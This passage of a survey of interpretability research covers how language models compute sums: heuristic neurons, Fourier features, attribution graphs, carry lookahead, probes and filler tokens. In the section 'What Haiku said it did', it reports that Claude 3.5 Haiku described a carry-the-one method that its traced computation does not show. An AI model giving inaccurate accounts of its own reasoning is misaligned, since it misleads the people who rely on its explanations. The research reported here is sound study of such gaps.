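Some heuristics are direct: the neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its condition. Others are indirect and seem to prepare information for later layers. For example, one neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Two such operands always add up to a number ending in 4 or 9, but nine of the ten number tokens whose scores the neuron raises most end in 2, so it would be useless as a direct shortcut to the answer.

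### Sorting the neurons

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues selected the 200 most influential neurons in each of the last 16 layers of Llama 3 8B, or 3,200 in total. An algorithm then compared every neuron with every rule:

1. Measure the neuron's activation on every pair of operands.
2. If the rule is about the answer, multiply each activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer.
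3. Count the pairs that fit the rule, and call this number *k*.
4. Take the *k* pairs with the highest values and find the share that fit the rule.
5. Assign the rule to the neuron if this share is at least 0.6.

This method gave at least one label to 91% of the neurons, but some labels are easy to get. About half of all pairs fit the rule "the first operand is even", so a neuron that had nothing to do with parity would score about 0.5. The multiplication in step 2 can also produce false labels. A neuron that is equally active on every sum, but whose output vector favours answers in the 250s, would get the label "total in the 250s" without responding to the total. Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and they acknowledge that their rules reflect patterns that people find easy to recognize.

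### How much of the accuracy the neurons account for

They measured this with a score called faithfulness:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

*NL* is the score of the right answer's token divided by the highest score of any token. *M* is the full model, *c* is the model with only the selected components working normally, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its average output. For addition, keeping six attention heads and all the MLPs gave a faithfulness of 0.97. Faithfulness stayed high when only 200 neurons, about 1.5%, were kept in each of the later MLP layers. However, faithfulness can be high even when the model answers wrongly. If the right answer scores 19 and the top-scoring wrong answer scores 20, *NL* is still 0.95.

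To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons labeled with a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the rule, and generally by less on other prompts. They attribute the remaining accuracy to overlap between rules, since every prompt fits several, and to neurons that don't respond to all the prompts they should.

In a second experiment, they switched off different neurons for each prompt, choosing those labeled with rules that fit its operands and correct answer. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels didn't fit. The labels therefore predict which neurons matter for which prompts, but this isn't strong evidence for separate rules. Many of these neurons have their labels because they raise the score of the right answer, so removing them should reduce accuracy however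 the model found that answer.

### How the bag forms during training

Nikankin and colleagues examined public checkpoints of EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B, which are copies of the model saved during training. They tested one every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, when the model first did arithmetic reasonably well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. Neurons that kept their labels to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at each checkpoint. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint.

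Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely to exist at any stage of training. I think this goes too far, because the fully trained Pythia model solves only 30% of additions with operands up to 300, while Llama 3 8B solves 97%. We can't tell from a model that never learned to add well whether better models develop a general procedure later in training.

Deng and colleagues make a similar argument about multiplication in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. They find that accuracy is U-shaped across the digits of the answer, with the lowest accuracy in the middle, and that this pattern matches how well simple rules using few input tokens can predict each digit. They argue that models learn these easy rules first and add more complex ones as training progresses. But long multiplication also takes more steps for the middle digits, so a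 model slowly learning a real algorithm might show the same pattern.

### Two routes through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its output without starting from a list of rules. Because individual neurons often have several unrelated functions, they trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its 30 million features are artificial neurons. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. To build an attribution graph for a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, then remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

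For "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main routes:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Features for an operand | "Add something near 57" | "Add something ending in 9" |
| Features for the pair | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Features for the total | "Near 92" | "Ends in 5" |

The rough route doesn't have to be very accurate. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and any estimate from 91 to 99 would give the same answer. An estimate of 89 would give 85, which is 10 too low. This arrangement needs no separate step to carry the 1 from 6 + 9, because the estimate already takes both full numbers into account.

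The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The replacement reproduces Haiku's activations imperfectly, and the graph represents the differences as unexplained "error nodes". The replacement also copies Haiku's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show why a position attends to a particular number. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism.

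The researchers therefore test the graphs by changing features in the original model. Some of these tests succeed automatically because the method holds earlier layers at the values the graph predicts, so the researchers regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence. For example, the swap changed the year in the journal citation from 1995 to 1998. The two-route account predicts this result because 1998 is the closest year to 1995 that ends in 8.

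The features Haiku uses to add behave more like reusable steps than isolated rules. The 6-plus-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where an interval of 38 or 39 minutes started at minute 6 and the model predicted an end at minute 45. Haiku can also use a total without stating it. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model to answer 9, but features for the type of expression also direct the 9 into the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

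### What Haiku said it did

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it did this sum, it described the school method, with a carried 1. They also traced how it produced the answer 95 in that conversation, and found the same groups of features as when the prompt was only the sum. The change of prompt therefore doesn't explain why Haiku's description differs from the traced computation.

The model's description is partly right, since Haiku does look up the last digit of 6 + 9. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1 or adding the tens digits separately. The graph is incomplete, so it can't prove that the model never carries, but it shows that the model has another way to get 95, which its explanation leaves out.

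### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

The division of labour in Haiku resembles one that Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They found that MLPs mainly use low frequencies (long periods) to approximate the total, while attention layers mainly use high frequencies (short periods) to work out remainders, such as whether the total is odd.

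In this description, Haiku would use long waves for its rough route and short waves for its last-digit route. However, the two accounts differ on which components perform the computation. Haiku's 6-plus-9 feature is part of the replacement for its MLPs, and the 28 shared neurons in one MLP of Llama 3.1 8B cover periods from 2 to 100.

It is also not obvious how attention would calculate remainders, since adding angles requires multiplying the encodings of the two operands. Attention could multiply them by changing its weights according to the operands, but an MLP seems better suited.

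Nikankin and colleagues object that Zhou and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on addition, and they regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. Fine-tuning could change how a model adds, but another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggests that the high-frequency features come from pre-training on ordinary text. Models trained from scratch on addition used only low frequencies and were less accurate. Starting a new model with a pre-trained model's number vectors fixed this.

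### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use different heuristics when a calculation is not laid out like "36 + 59 =". They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons in the later layers of three Llama 3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) by their effect on the answer in each format.

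The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less further down. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons shared by all three formats preserved almost all of the model's addition performance, measured by faithfulness, when the other neurons in the later MLPs were held at their averages. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing random ones had little effect. The attention heads and the first 16 layers were left intact throughout, so this tests only the later MLPs.

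Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that failures arise from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

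However, the copied activations may already contain the answer. By the later layers of a successful run, the neurons are writing the correct total, so copying them could simply transfer it. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share a way of producing answers, but it doesn't show where the failed run went wrong. The error could have occurred much earlier, when the model was gathering the operands. Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted version of Llama 3 8B failed at that kind of prompt even though it could still solve written sums.

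The labels varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. Naganna and colleagues applied the same classification in each format and found that 54% of the shared addition neurons got exactly the same types of rule in all three, compared with 20% to 25% for the other operations. Partial agreement was well above chance. Either the neurons change their role somewhat with the format, or the labels only approximately describe what the neurons do.

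If a model uses the same neurons across formats, it is less likely to have memorized particular strings of text. This doesn't show whether the model uses a bag of heuristics or the Clock, because it could reuse either one across formats.

### When a wave looks like a rule

A neuron that is part of a Fourier computation can get a heuristic label with a perfect score. Suppose its activation follows

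$$a_n = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(x-2)}{5}\right)$$

where *x* is the first operand. It is most active when *x* is 2, 7, 12 and so on. One fifth of the pairs fit the rule "*x* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5", and these are exactly the fifth on which the neuron is most active. The same happens with other waves:

| The neuron follows a wave with | It is most active when | Label |
|---|---|---|
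| Period 2 in the first operand | The operand is even | Remainder |
| Period 10 in the second operand | The operand ends in 8 | Digit pattern |
| Period 100 in the total | The total's tens digit is 6 | Digit pattern |
| A period longer than all the totals | The total is in one interval | Range |

For the rows about the total, the neuron must also favour the matching answers. With that condition, the classification can't distinguish a collection of separate rules from a set of waves.

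Some of the published examples look much like waves. One addition neuron in the last layer of Llama 3 8B has the label "tens digit 6", and its top tokens include 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963. Another has the label "tens digit 5", although its top ten tokens are the numbers from 250 to 259, which would also fit a pure range rule. The label requires the neuron to contribute strongly on 60% of the sums with tens digit 5. With operands up to 300, only 28% of those sums are in the 250s. The neuron must therefore also contribute strongly on sums in several other ranges with tens digit 5, as a wave of period 100 would.

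Other neurons don't fit the waves described so far. A subtraction neuron in layer 29 is labelled "the result is divisible by 8", and its top ten tokens are all multiples of 16, such as 192, 384 and 768, which are common in computing. Neither 8 nor 16 is among the periods that researchers have found for addition. Nikankin and colleagues also kept rules for remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, but dropped 12 and 14 because no neuron fitted them, so some neurons apparently did fit the odd divisors in at least one of the four operations. A Fourier account could add a new period for each of these neurons, but with enough periods it could describe almost anything, including a bag of heuristics.

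The two sides may also be describing different steps. In Llama 3 8B, probes can read the total by about layer 19. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified come equally from layers 16 to 31, so three quarters of them are after layer 19. In Naganna and colleagues' counts, nearly four fifths of the labels for shared addition neurons on symbolic sums are about the result rather than the operands, so many of the later neurons could be converting a total into token scores after earlier layers have done the adding. The case for the Clock in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B is mainly about those earlier layers.

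### Experiments that could settle it

The best test would be to replace the neurons with their descriptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark did half of this in GPT-J by replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted lines and waves. Nikankin and colleagues switched labelled neurons off but didn't replace them with their rules. Someone could make each neuron active when its rule applies and inactive otherwise, then count the sums the model still gets right. A fair comparison of the waves and the rules would have to account for the waves' greater flexibility, because the wave fits used 27 adjustable numbers per neuron and most of the rules use only one or two.

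Testing larger numbers would also help, because a neuron with a rule for one range of totals should stay inactive on every total outside it, while a neuron that follows a wave should become active again after each period. Llama 3 8B has single tokens for numbers up to 999, so researchers could classify neurons using small operands and then check their responses to totals between 600 and 999.

The two explanations also differ in how the neurons work together. If the neurons are separate rules, each should support suitable answers on its own, and switching one off should mostly weaken those answers. In the Clock, only the combined output of a group of neurons has the right angle, so a single neuron's output may not point to the right answer. Switching one off should then shift the combined angle and favour particular wrong answers, even ones that neuron doesn't support. Feucht and colleagues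 found this kind of cooperation among the 28 neurons in layer 18, which is the best evidence so far that neurons with rule-like responses can be parts of a single computation. They didn't test whether the neurons in the last layers work this way.

Errors are less useful for deciding between the two, because either a poor rough estimate or a misread circle of period 100 can make the answer off by 10.

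### What neither description explains

Neither account can predict which calculations a model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it didn't. The failures had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics wasn't the cause. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower in the failures, but the model errs when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, so an explanation would also have to cover what raised the wrong answer's score. The Clock explains why errors of 10 are common, but not why a model gets one total wrong and another right.

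Some neurons fit neither description well. About 9% of the influential neurons in Llama 3 8B matched none of the rules, and Nikankin and colleagues couldn't find a clear pattern when they inspected these neurons by eye. The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also don't correspond neatly to the steps of the Clock on plain sums.

Both accounts also leave out how the model determines that it should add, and which numbers to add. The plus sign makes this easy in "36 + 59 =". In a citation or a table of observations, Haiku must infer it from context before it can use the 6-plus-9 feature, and Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future research.

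## Carries, long numbers and more than two operands

Most of the experiments so far used sums whose answer is a single token. Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 models write one digit per token, so they must output the first digit of the answer before the others.

To add 256 + 347 on paper, you start at the right: 6 + 7 = 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. Finally, 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 603. The model has to write the 6 first. The hundreds add up to 5, and a carry from the tens would make that 6. But the tens add up to 9, which produces a carry only if the units produce one. With 343 in place of 347, the answer would be 599.

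The units affect the first digit only when the tens add up to 9. A smaller total never produces a carry, and a larger one always does. With random digits, the tens add up to 9 in only 10% of sums, so a model that ignored the units would still usually get the first digit right.

### The one-digit lookahead rule

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models take this shortcut. Under their rule, the model works out each digit from its own column and the next column to the right, and ignores the rest. Let *t_i* be the total of the operands' digits in column *i*, where the units are column 0. The estimated carry into column *i* is one of two values:

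$$\hat{c}_i \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1} + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}, \qquad c_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{9k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here *k* is the number of operands, *c*_max is the largest carry a column can receive, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The first value is the carry if the next column receives none, and the second is the carry if the next column receives *c*_max. If the values differ, the rule picks one at random. The predicted digit is the last digit of *t_i* + *ĉ_i*. For the hundreds digit of 256 + 347, the two values are 0 and 1, so the rule gives 5 or 6 with equal probability.

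With more operands, carries can be larger, and more totals leave the carry open:

| Operands | Next-column totals that leave the carry open | Predicted accuracy on the first digit | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 3 | 8, 9, 18, 19 | 92.8% | about 90% |
| 4 | 7–9, 17–19, 27–29 | 87.8% | about 85% |
| 10 | All except multiples of 10 | 55.5% | about 55% |

The third column contains the published predictions, which treat every possible total as equally likely. But two random digits add up to 9 far more often than to 0 or 18. The last column corrects for this.

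On two-operand sums, Gemma 2 2B got 92.2% of first digits right, Mistral 7B got 94.0% and Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%. As Baeumel and colleagues added operands, accuracy fell roughly along the predicted curve, then dropped below it at about eight operands. A model with the same lookahead could beat the curve by guessing more sensibly, although they call it a very precise upper bound. For example, when the next column of a four-operand sum totals 7, only an incoming carry of 3 would change the first digit, and that happens about 4% of the time. A model that always picked the likelier carry would get about 94% of first digits right with four operands. The match with the curve is therefore weaker evidence for that lookahead than it seems, since a model with a longer lookahead and some unrelated mistakes could produce the same accuracy.

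A more direct test used five sets of 100 two-operand sums with different carries. The table gives the accuracy on the hundreds digit:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens total 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
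| Tens total 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors are concentrated where the rule predicts them. But a model that used only the hundreds and tens couldn't distinguish the last two types of sum. However often it guessed "carry", its accuracies on the two would add up to about 100%. The actual accuracies add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B, so all three models must get some information from the units.

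Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes on the activations the model uses to write the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma 2 9B, the probes identified the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. But to write the hundreds digit, a model only needs information about whether the units produce a carry, and a probe for the exact digit could miss that.

Llama 3 8B got at least 99% of hundreds digits right on all five sets, presumably because it writes a three-digit answer as one token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit operands, so that carries had to cross between tokens. In 111382 + 111634, the last three digits of each number add up to 1016, so the first token of the answer is 223 instead of 222. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the carry into it started two columns away, as it does here. Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern. Its accuracy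 was 48% on such sums, 67% when the carry started in the next column and 79% when there were no carries. The tests didn't include sums in which the next column totals 9 and no carry arrives, so we can't tell from them whether Llama guesses at distant carries or leaves them out.

### Neurons for single digits

If a model works out each digit from nearby columns, it may have separate components for separate digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for MLP neurons that respond to the calculation in one column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units. A neuron involved in the units digit should respond similarly to all three. They measured this with the Fisher score, which in its standard form is

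$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

where *c* is a calculation such as 7 + 1, *n_c* is the number of prompts that contain it in the chosen column, *μ_c* and *σ_c*² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and *μ* is its mean over all prompts. A high score means that the activation depends strongly on that column.

They then patched the neurons for one digit from a source sum into a base sum, using only sums without carries. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, patching the units neurons should give 573. The table shows how often a patch changed the model's answer to the predicted number:

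| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These models write a three-digit answer as one token, so tokenization doesn't force them to treat the digits separately. The separation is only partial, though. The three groups together contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers studied in Llama 3 8B. Patching that model's units neurons lowered the probability of the base answer by 79 percentage points, but the predicted answer, with just the units digit taken from the source, gained only 31. Answers that also had the source's tens digit gained 11, and answers that weren't a mixture of the two results gained about 30.

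Baeumel and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring neurons look like the heuristic neurons described in the previous section. One neuron in the units group responds to even results, and one in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999. They suggest that such heuristics may be parts of digit-by-digit addition, though they inspected only a small sample.

The same neurons behave differently with carries in different models. In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues patched the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. In the first sum, 7 + 5 produces a carry, so the patched answer would be 582 if the patch transferred the carry and 572 if it changed only the units digit. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582, so Llama apparently handles carries outside these neurons.

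In Gemma 2 9B, the tens neurons pass on a carry. While the model writes the hundreds digit, it has a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller group for the tens in layers 28–31, and none that scored high enough for the units. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues took 200 pairs of sums and patched the tens neurons from one sum into the other, for example from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of the original hundreds digit, 5 in this example, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next digit, 6, rose by 48.8. The source's answer starts with 8, so the patch didn't just copy its hundreds digit. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the tens to determine whether to carry, but it doesn't rule out that the units also affect the carry through other components.

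### Attention heads that pass on carries

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, looked for the attention heads that bring information about carries to the position that writes the next digit. They studied Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which all use one token per digit. They paired sums that differ in whether a carry arises in a given column. They then replaced a head's value vector (what later positions receive from a token) at the digit that decides the carry in one of the two runs.

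When that digit was one column to the right, replacing the vector in a single head of Mistral changed the probability of the carried digit by up to 52 percentage points, compared with at most 2.3 points when that digit was two columns away. The most important heads attend to the two digits in the next column, and their attention moves one column to the right with each digit the model writes.

Wang and colleagues then zeroed these heads' attention to the deciding digits. On sums with a carry from the next column, Mistral's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 34.8% and Gemma's from 99.3% to 1.5%, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by less than three points. Nearly all the changed answers were the right sum with the carry left out, so adding a column's digits and receiving a carry seem to be separate steps.

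For longer chains of carries, the heads no longer attend clearly to the right digits. Mistral assigned almost the same probabilities to the first digits of 13337 + 16663 = 30000 and 13337 + 16662 = 29999, where the deciding carry would have to pass through three columns that each total 9. Together with the 148% figure above, this suggests that Mistral looks ahead reliably by one column, partially by two and hardly at all by four.

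To test how much the missing carries matter, Wang and colleagues adjusted the attention weights while the model was adding. If a carry was due, they increased the heads' attention to the digits where it started. If not, they set the attention to the next column to zero. This raised Mistral's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2.98% to 38.21%. However, a program worked out from the operands whether each carry was due, so the model didn't have to do the step it does worst on its own. The result shows that the rest of its addition often works once it has the carries.

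Extra attention helped less as carry chains got longer. It raised Mistral's accuracy from 30.0% to 41.8% for chains of four columns, but only from 17.9% to 19.2% for chains of ten. Wang and colleagues conclude that the value vectors lose information about distant carries. Extra attention also couldn't correct the main source of errors in long sums, misalignment, where the model adds digits from different columns. At 60 digits, accuracy was still only 0.22%.

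### Carries as a matter of degree

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, give an explanation that would account for the fading. They propose that a model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, instead of deciding column by column:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here *r*₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, *r*₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 256 + 347, Φ is 9/10 + 13/100 = 1.03, so the carry is 1. For 256 + 343, Φ is 0.99, so there is no carry. If the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise, the model will often get these two sums wrong, because both values of Φ are so close to 1.

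The noise account does not require a fixed limit of one column. In a sum of two numbers, the next three columns contribute up to 1.8, 0.18 and 0.018 to Φ, so even a little noise hides distant columns. Under the strict lookahead rule, 250 + 340 is as risky as 256 + 343 because the tens total 9 in both, whereas under the noise account it should be safer because its Φ is only 0.90.

Wen and colleagues studied 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. In the final layer, activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write and are ordered by carry within each cluster. Activations with Φ near 0.9 lie closer to the next digit's cluster than those with Φ near 0.1, and the activations for most wrong answers lie between clusters. This evidence comes mainly from maps and probes of the activations, so it doesn't establish that the model computes its carries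 from Φ.

The same kind of error occurs in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. They called an error a "close carry" when the first wrong digit was one too high and the adjacent column totalled 9, or one too low and the adjacent column totalled 10, counting any carry into that column. Close carries and misalignment together accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while the other two models more often misaligned the numbers. GPT-5, whose tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, did better when the length was a multiple of three.

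Bie and colleagues found that errors on close carries are roughly independent. If a model misses each close carry with probability *p*, it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 100-digit sum contains about 19 close carries on average, so a model with a 2% error rate per close carry would get them all right 68% of the time.

When a model writes out its working, different sums become hard, because it can read earlier carries from its own text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that three versions of a model got 96.8–100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6–73.8% when the digits suggested a long chain of carries but didn't form one.

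### What activations contain when the answer is wrong

A model that writes 503 for 256 + 347 might still encode the correct first digit, 6, in its activations. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this on three-digit sums in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They selected 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes on the activations at the equals sign. In the last layers, probes identified the first digit of the model's answer about 92% of the time. Other probes identified the correct first digit more than 90% of the time, although the model wrote a different one in half the sums.

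To check whether the probes had done the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the operands at layer 5. These probes recovered each digit with 88–100% accuracy, but no probe could predict the correct answer well until much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later activations contain partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probes learn to refine.

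Another possible explanation is that the probes identify the correct digit without the model having worked it out. If the model's errors mostly occur when the tens total 9, as in the sums that Baeumel and colleagues tested, then selecting equal numbers of right and wrong answers makes such sums much more common among the wrong ones. A probe could learn that when the tens total 9, the correct digit is usually the one the model is not about to write. Testing the probes only on sums whose tens total 9, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, would distinguish the two explanations.

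The same concern applies to the probes that Sun and colleagues trained to detect errors, which were more than 90% accurate but might be detecting hard sums rather than errors. The probes are still useful as warnings, and those trained on plain sums were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems. But when Sun and colleagues prompted the model to redo the steps that a probe had flagged, it corrected at most 11.8% of its errors, so if it contains the right answer, it can't easily use it.

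### Which digits a model learns first

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000. The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, whereas people learn to add from the units upward. The order was the same even when the models had to write the answer backwards, which would let them work from right to left as people do. It was also the same in models with 20 and 100 million parameters, and in a pre-trained model with a billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned on the task.

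Zhao and colleagues explain this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. Let *a* be an operand's digit in some column, *e* the answer's digit in the same column, and *c* the carry from that column into the next one to the left. For random operands,

$$I(a;e) = 0, \qquad I(a;e \mid c) > 0$$

An operand's digit alone doesn't help to predict the answer's digit in the same column, because the other operands' digits are random, but it does help when combined with the carry out of that column. In a sum of two numbers, for instance, if one operand's digit is 7 and the column produces no carry, the answer's digit must be 7, 8 or 9. The thousands digit is the exception because it depends on the overall size of the sum, so an operand's hundreds digit helps to predict it from the start. As the model learns the higher digits, it also learns about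 the carries into them, which make the lower digits easier to learn.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The models then learned none of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same happened in the backwards format when the researchers left the thousands digit correct but didn't train the models to predict it.

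A model that learns in this order can predict the first digit fairly well before it can add the units, which is consistent with a short lookahead. But Zhao and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal mechanisms, so they can't say whether the order of learning causes the errors with carries. When they gave word problems more clauses, and so more operands, all ten open language models they tested became less accurate, often because a model left out a number or added it twice, errors that have little to do with carries.

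### Good encodings and a local rule

These errors suggest that the model applies a general rule for combining digits, but one that depends mainly on neighbouring columns. They don't suggest that models encode operands badly, since the digits that decide the carry in 256 + 347 are all in the prompt, and Sun and colleagues could decode each digit of such operands early in the network using probes. The errors also don't look like failures of recall, which should depend on how rare a pair of numbers is and not on whether the tens total 9.

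If so, a model should be able to learn a longer lookahead without a new way of encoding numbers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on sums with carry chains of up to ten columns, after which it solved 91.7% of sums with ten-column chains. The model kept its old heads for short chains and developed two new kinds. One appears to detect where a chain leads, and the other attends directly to the digit where the carry starts. Disabling the first kind reduced accuracy on four-column chains from 99.7% to 55.4%, and disabling the second reduced it to 51.6%. Both results are close to what the model would get by guessing whether a carry arrives. Accuracy on chains of one or two columns stayed at 100%. The new mechanism also has a limited range, since accuracy dropped sharply on chains longer than those in the training data.

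## Sums of numbers the prompt does not state

The question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" is a stricter test than "36 + 59 =", because the model has to recall 74 and 6 instead of copying them from the prompt. The model is also unlikely to have memorized the total, because the first hundred elements form 4,950 pairs and hardly anyone has a reason to write down their sums.

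### One recalled number, then two

Brauer and colleagues gave models two tasks of this kind. In the one-fact task, the model recalls a number and adds it to a two-digit number stated in the question, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The recalled numbers are mostly ages at death and atomic numbers. They kept a fact only if the model got it right at least three times out of four when asked for it alone. In the two-fact task, the model adds the atomic numbers of two elements. Each prompt contained five solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately with only a number.

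They also put filler tokens between the question and the answer. These were dots, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, or the letters of the alphabet.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler | Filler used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | about 72% | 100–500 tokens |
| Two-fact | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% | 50 dots |
| Two-fact | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% | Counting to 50 |

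Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, so these sums are hard even for very large models. DeepSeek V3 could recall the facts in the one-fact task and presumably has little trouble adding two-digit numbers stated in the prompt, but it failed almost half the time when it had to do both the recall and the addition before writing anything.

The small gain for DeepSeek V3 on two-fact sums is the net result of changes in both directions. With counting filler, 135 of 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right. The significance level that Brauer and colleagues report for this comparison implies that about 85 others changed from right to wrong.

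### What the dots add

Each filler dot gives the model another position at which to compute, but no information about tungsten and no extra layers. At layer 40, a position can use only what earlier positions had computed by layer 39, so any chain of steps from the question to the answer has to fit into the same number of layers, however many dots there are. Filler should therefore help most with work the model can do in parallel, such as recalling 74 at one position and 6 at another.

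The gains don't follow this logic very well. The two-fact task has the most obvious parallel work, but DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 percentage points on it, compared with 18 on the one-fact task and 30 on a task with chained equations, where each step depends on the previous result. Perhaps the extra positions help mainly by repeating the same computation, so that a weak result at one position matters less.

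Filler dots placed before the question didn't help, which is expected because the model can't process a question at positions that come before it. Scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 points less than ordered ones on the one-fact task.

Attention patterns show that the model does use the dots. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the position that produces the answer gives at most 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, this falls to 3–4% at the same layer, and the dots get 13% if there are ten of them and 18% if there are a hundred. Most of the remaining attention goes to the instructions and the solved examples. The dots attend to the question and to each other, so the answer position seems to get much of its information about the question through them.

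### Where each number becomes readable

Brauer and colleagues looked for the operands by applying the logit lens at every layer and position and checking whether the top-ranked number was the operand they sought. The table shows where this worked best in DeepSeek V3, which has about 60 layers. It covers the 244 sums that the model got right out of 1,000 two-fact sums with ten dots.

| Value | Best position | Layer | Ranked first among numbers |
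|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second operand | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The position that produces the answer | 59 | 88.5% |

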